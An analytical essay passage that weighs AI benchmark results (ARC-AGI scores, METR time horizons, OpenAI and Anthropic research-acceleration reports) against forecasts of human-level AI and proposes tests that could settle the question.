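| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 76% or 88%, depending on spending |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
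| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its setup |

The grid puzzles may be partly shallow too. Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Vakde reports that a small network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 (*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*). Neither program could hold a conversation or prove a theorem. The fixed format also lets developers practise on similar puzzles, even if they never see the test. When a start-up reached 75% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in late 2025, the news site The Decoder treated the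 result as another benchmark beaten through optimisation (*The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to dismiss as a shallow task. It consists of small games with no instructions, so players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. That spring the best models scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it had only the notes it chose to keep.

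The foundation uses the notes-only setup to compare companies on equal terms. The other setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. Low notes-only scores can reflect poor memory as well as poor learning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

ARC Prize also counted how many actions Astra needed, which is close to what Chollet and Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, often by writing a game's rules as short logical statements and planning from them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 76% while running on a single graphics processor with no internet access. It tests guesses about each game and saves the confirmed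 rules in files, without adjusting any weights on the test games. *Deep Learning with Python* called language models "helpless" when a problem had no direct equivalent in their training data. That is no longer true of systems that can experiment and keep records.

The best systems have gone from failing at unfamiliar games to learning most of them in fewer moves than a typical person, which a table of stored answers could not do. These results don't prove that the models are efficient learners in Chollet's full sense, because the action counts cover only the new game. They leave out the model's earlier training, which covered far more than any person could read or play in a lifetime. The results are also limited to games with a small grid, turns and a definite way to win.

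The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Earlier ARC tests were persuasive because people could solve them easily and machines couldn't. If most people can't solve the new one either, a machine's failure will be weak evidence that it hasn't reached human level.

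## What does the record predict for human-level cognition?

Success at single tasks bears on human-level cognition only if some argument connects the two. The usual one runs like this:

1. Human-level cognition is a collection of mental tasks.
2. Somebody can set limits for each task and agree with others on a score.
3. Learners will come to match people at every task that has limits and a score.
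4. Therefore learners will reach human-level cognition.

The third step requires less than the learner claim, since a machine only has to match people. Ciphers probably refute the learner claim, but they don't count against this step because people can't predict them either. The evidence for the step is also good wherever a machine can easily make many attempts and a computer can check the answers. The first two steps are less well supported, and so is the unstated assumption that a machine able to do every part of a job can do the whole job.

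### Who picks the tasks, and what do the scores measure?

People who build tests prefer tasks they can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks it uses to measure time horizons as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. The comparison between models and people is fair, because both generally get the same instructions. But most paid work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced colleague could do.

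New kinds of work are also a problem, since a tester in 1990 could not have included running a company's social media accounts. A test could include learning an unfamiliar job as a task, as the ARC-AGI-3 games do on a very small scale. But with a real job, each attempt would take months and people might disagree about the score. Including that task therefore supports the second step of the argument but weakens the third, because the evidence that learners succeed is weakest where attempts are slow and scores are disputed.

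High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch's index of general capability. Code can pass every test and still be code that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain. METR likewise found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it ran automatic checks.

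Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does, so a ten-point gain doesn't show how much better a model has become. If he is right, nobody can say that AI is 80% of the way to human level. Researchers can still say whether a machine does a stated task as well as a stated group of people, because that requires only a ranking.

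### Twenty steps in a row

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) observed that AI agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. This can happen even when each step is likely to succeed. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 200 steps, it is less than one in 28,000.

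The picture changes if the agent checks each step and tries again when it finds a mistake. Let *c* be the share of mistakes that the check catches. Each attempt is right with probability 0.95, and wrong but unnoticed with probability 0.05 × (1 − *c*). Otherwise the agent repeats the step. So the step eventually comes out right with probability

0.95 / [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − *c*)].

| Share of mistakes caught | 20 steps | 200 steps |
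|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 59% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 81% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A 200-step job would probably fail in the third row and probably succeed in the fourth, although the agent is no better at any single step. Retrying failed steps adds only about 5% to the work, and it is a large part of why models can write very long proofs in Lean, where the checker catches nearly every invalid step.

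The calculation assumes that a second attempt at a step has the same 95% chance of success as the first. If the mistakes come from steps the agent can never do, finding them doesn't help, and the 20-step job stays at 36% even with a perfect check. Real failures seem to be a mixture of random slips and steps the agent can't do. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips alone would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks.

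A single weak step can therefore hold back a whole system. If nineteen steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, the whole job succeeds just under 10% of the time. But if an employer gave the weak step to a person, the machine would complete all nineteen of the others 98% of the time. *On Jaggedness* predicts that companies will reorganise work in this way, building new sequences from the tasks that AI does reliably. AI could then take over much of the work without being able to do any existing job from start to finish.

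Work that depends on judgement is the hardest to check. A program with a missing bracket fails immediately, but a badly chosen research project may look promising for a year. So an agent that is equally skilled at the individual steps of two jobs could still complete much longer tasks in the one with quick feedback.

### A working week of checkable tasks

METR's measurements show how long those stretches have become. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's predicted chance of success is

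1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *b* is 1, the horizon at an 80% success rate is a quarter of *h*. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent itself may need only a fraction of the time.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable AI models. Its suite had 228 tasks, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR later labelled any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

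METR published a new version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The enlarged suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the checkable tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

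Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. METR earlier estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and a little over four months when it counted only models released since 2023. If horizons kept growing at the present pace from a working week of 40 hours, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around the middle of 2028.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's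 failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. It is also possible, though untested, that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If so, it underestimated how long those tasks take most professionals, and correcting this could change the doubling time too.

Results were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which its researchers scored, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. An evaluation near the bar is apparently not always useful, but models have improved at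 one of the tasks in the suite that are hardest to check.

### What researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from 18 November, uses a different source of evidence. It estimates how often coding agents finish, without human help, the work that OpenAI's own researchers give them. The figures in the first two rows below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve to those figures, with each band of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint.

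| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the last row extends it well below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the same figures can give opposite impressions depending on the success rate chosen. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite. At 80% success, it hardly moved, because success improved more on the long tasks than on the short ones, which flattened the curve. On METR's own tasks, the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

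The figures have several limitations. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, and it cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rates understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs suit an agent. The human times are estimates. An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

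From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The code is easier to check, because engineers can test it, while watching for problems takes some judgement. So the difficulty of checking an answer can't fully explain where agents fail. The size and untidiness of the existing system probably matter too.

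### Are the benchmarks misleading?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the famous charts. Naam compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam also compares OpenAI's central estimate with a reconstruction of the best horizon on 1 September. The reconstructed horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes.

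He blames a selection effect. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out much of the messiness of real work. He credits METR with trying to fix this problem and doesn't accuse it of hiding it.

Naam's post acknowledges three objections. First, his benchmark horizons are converted from Epoch's index of general capability, which may not be the ideal measure. Second, Anthropic, which has released less detailed figures, may be far ahead of the two companies he examined. Third, some tasks may be impossible, and this objection most weakens the choice of an 80% threshold. If nobody could complete 15% of the jobs that researchers delegate, perhaps because the idea doesn't work or the instructions leave something out, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. A fair comparison would require a human assistant's success rate on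 the same jobs, which is missing from both companies' figures in Naam's comparison.

Naam has shown that a horizon of a working week on METR's suite doesn't mean a researcher can hand an agent a week's work and expect it back finished. His claim that capabilities are growing far more slowly than the charts suggest is less well supported, because it depends on the 80% threshold. At the 50% threshold, OpenAI's figures show rapid growth.

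### Do hard-to-check tasks merely lag?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that AI performance will plateau at a lower level on tasks that are hard to check. This is plausible, because a learner without a reliable score has to learn by imitation instead.

Benjamin Todd (2026) disagrees in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, arguing that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving at it slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on unverifiable tasks and is catching up. He argues that some answers are just harder to check than others, and that if checking takes a week instead of a second, the usual training methods still work but take longer. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others.

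His best example is a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and models both score each argument, and researchers compare the scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another test measures research taste, or skill at choosing informative experiments, by how well a model performs with a fixed amount of computing. Progress on it sped up around the start of 2026. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

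Todd's examples from the market are weaker. He reports that about a fifth of books in 2026 were more than 25% AI-generated and that such books earned about 10% of revenue. These sales show that people buy the books, but not that a machine can plan and write a good novel. Readers in a New York Times quiz preferred AI passages to ones by famous authors more than half the time, but a passage is much easier to write well than a book.

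Todd's graphs, like any collection of test results, also leave out the tasks that are hardest to score. The philosophy test measures agreement with experts, so it can show that a model has reached their level but is poorly suited to showing that it has surpassed them. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it might not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

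Todd has good evidence that AI is improving at hard-to-check work. Ord's suspicion is harder to test, because it concerns where improvement stops. If a model's score rises from 5% to 10% to 20% in successive years, a curve that levels off at 60% and one that levels off at 100% could both fit those results well. METR says it doesn't fit a levelling curve to its time horizons for much the same reason, since tiny differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. METR's data show no sign of a ceiling yet, but they come mostly from tasks that a computer can check.

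### AI research as a test case

AI research matters more to this dispute than other jobs, because a machine that did it well could help remove its own weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to internal data to examine how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

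Outsiders can't assess much of this. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The clearest public figure is a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores, which shows that progress sped up but not why. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

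Tom Davidson, whose base rates gave about an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, now thinks machines will fully automate AI research sooner than he had believed. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure what would happen next. Researchers have roughly doubled their speed with extra machine labour without running out of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research speed, though he thinks it could still become the limit later. Some new methods may work only in larger models, and companies can't discover those without more chips, however many AI researchers they run.

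The speedup came before machines were any good at the parts of the work that need the most judgement. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. If Anthropic's researchers work similarly, machines with weak judgement can still greatly speed up people with good judgement. Todd goes further and suggests that finding more efficient learning methods is a checkable task, since a company can train a model and measure the result. Such methods might then help with tasks that are hard to check. This is possible, but each full-sized trial is expensive, and nobody knows whether the method that works best on checkable tasks would also improve judgement.

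### Dates and what they refer to

Current forecasts of human-level AI range from next year to the middle of the century. They also refer to different achievements.

| Forecaster | What machines would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": the kinds of thinking that people can typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
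| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the *AI 2027* scenario | End of 2027 |
| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Superforecasters in the same poll | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called his 65% estimate provisional, according to Digg. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human breadth. Legg's "minimal" AGI has to match ordinary people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk-based occupation. Legg's date and the panel's are therefore compatible.

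The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If machines matched ordinary human thinking in 2027, two more decades would be a long time for them to become excellent accountants and lawyers. The panel also answered in April and May, before the results in mathematics and the evidence of faster research at Anthropic. But the condition "if it happens this century" makes the medians earlier than they would be if respondents could answer "never". Legg and Hassabis help lead a company that is trying to build the technology, so they know more than most forecasters about what is coming but also have reasons to sound confident.

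According to the Free Press Journal, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test is much harder than his definition requires. Success would be strong evidence that a machine can produce new ideas, but failure would show little about human-level cognition, since almost every human would fail too.

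The AI Futures Project has relied heavily on METR's work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the team calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A machine that could do any job of any length would have an infinite horizon, so at some point horizons would have to grow faster than a steady doubling allows. The project's dates depend strongly on how much faster, and there is little data for estimating that. By its makers' own scoring, progress in July was about 75% as fast as the original scenario predicted. If that pace continued, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2028. Mowshowitz, by contrast, reads METR's report on Anthropic as putting the speedup of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the team's more recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon.

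### What would settle it?

Some of these disagreements should become easier to judge by about 2028.

| What to measure | Would favour an early arrival | Would favour a long gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success on delegated research | The 80% horizon reaches several hours | It stays under an hour while benchmark horizons reach months |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Models match experts by mid-2028 and keep improving at related work | Scores level off below the experts |
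| Designing evaluations | METR's staff regularly use ones that AI designed | Staff still reject nearly all of them |
| Growth of time horizons | Doubling continues every three or four months | Doubling slows markedly |
| Pace of AI research | The speedup grows well beyond twofold without faster growth in computing | It stalls because experiments need more chips |

Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of companies' computing spending. Companies could cheaply multiply that spending while it was small, but they couldn't keep multiplying it for long once it was large. METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then. If it doesn't appear in 2027 either, this argument for a longer wait will have failed.

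The first row of the table needs better data than companies now publish. They could give human assistants a random sample of the same delegated jobs, have reviewers grade the work without knowing who did it, and keep the mix of jobs constant from year to year. This would separate jobs that agents can't do from jobs that nobody can, and show whether success rates are rising because agents have improved or because researchers have learned what to ask for.

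The ability to learn a new kind of work would need a separate test. An employer could give an agent and several new recruits a job that the agent's developers had not trained it to do, and compare how quickly each improved over six months. An agent that began well but made the same mistakes in the sixth month as in the first would have shown a wide range of existing skills, but not the ability to learn on the job. If the agent kept pace with the recruits in several unrelated jobs, that would be much stronger evidence of human-level cognition than another year of longer time horizons.
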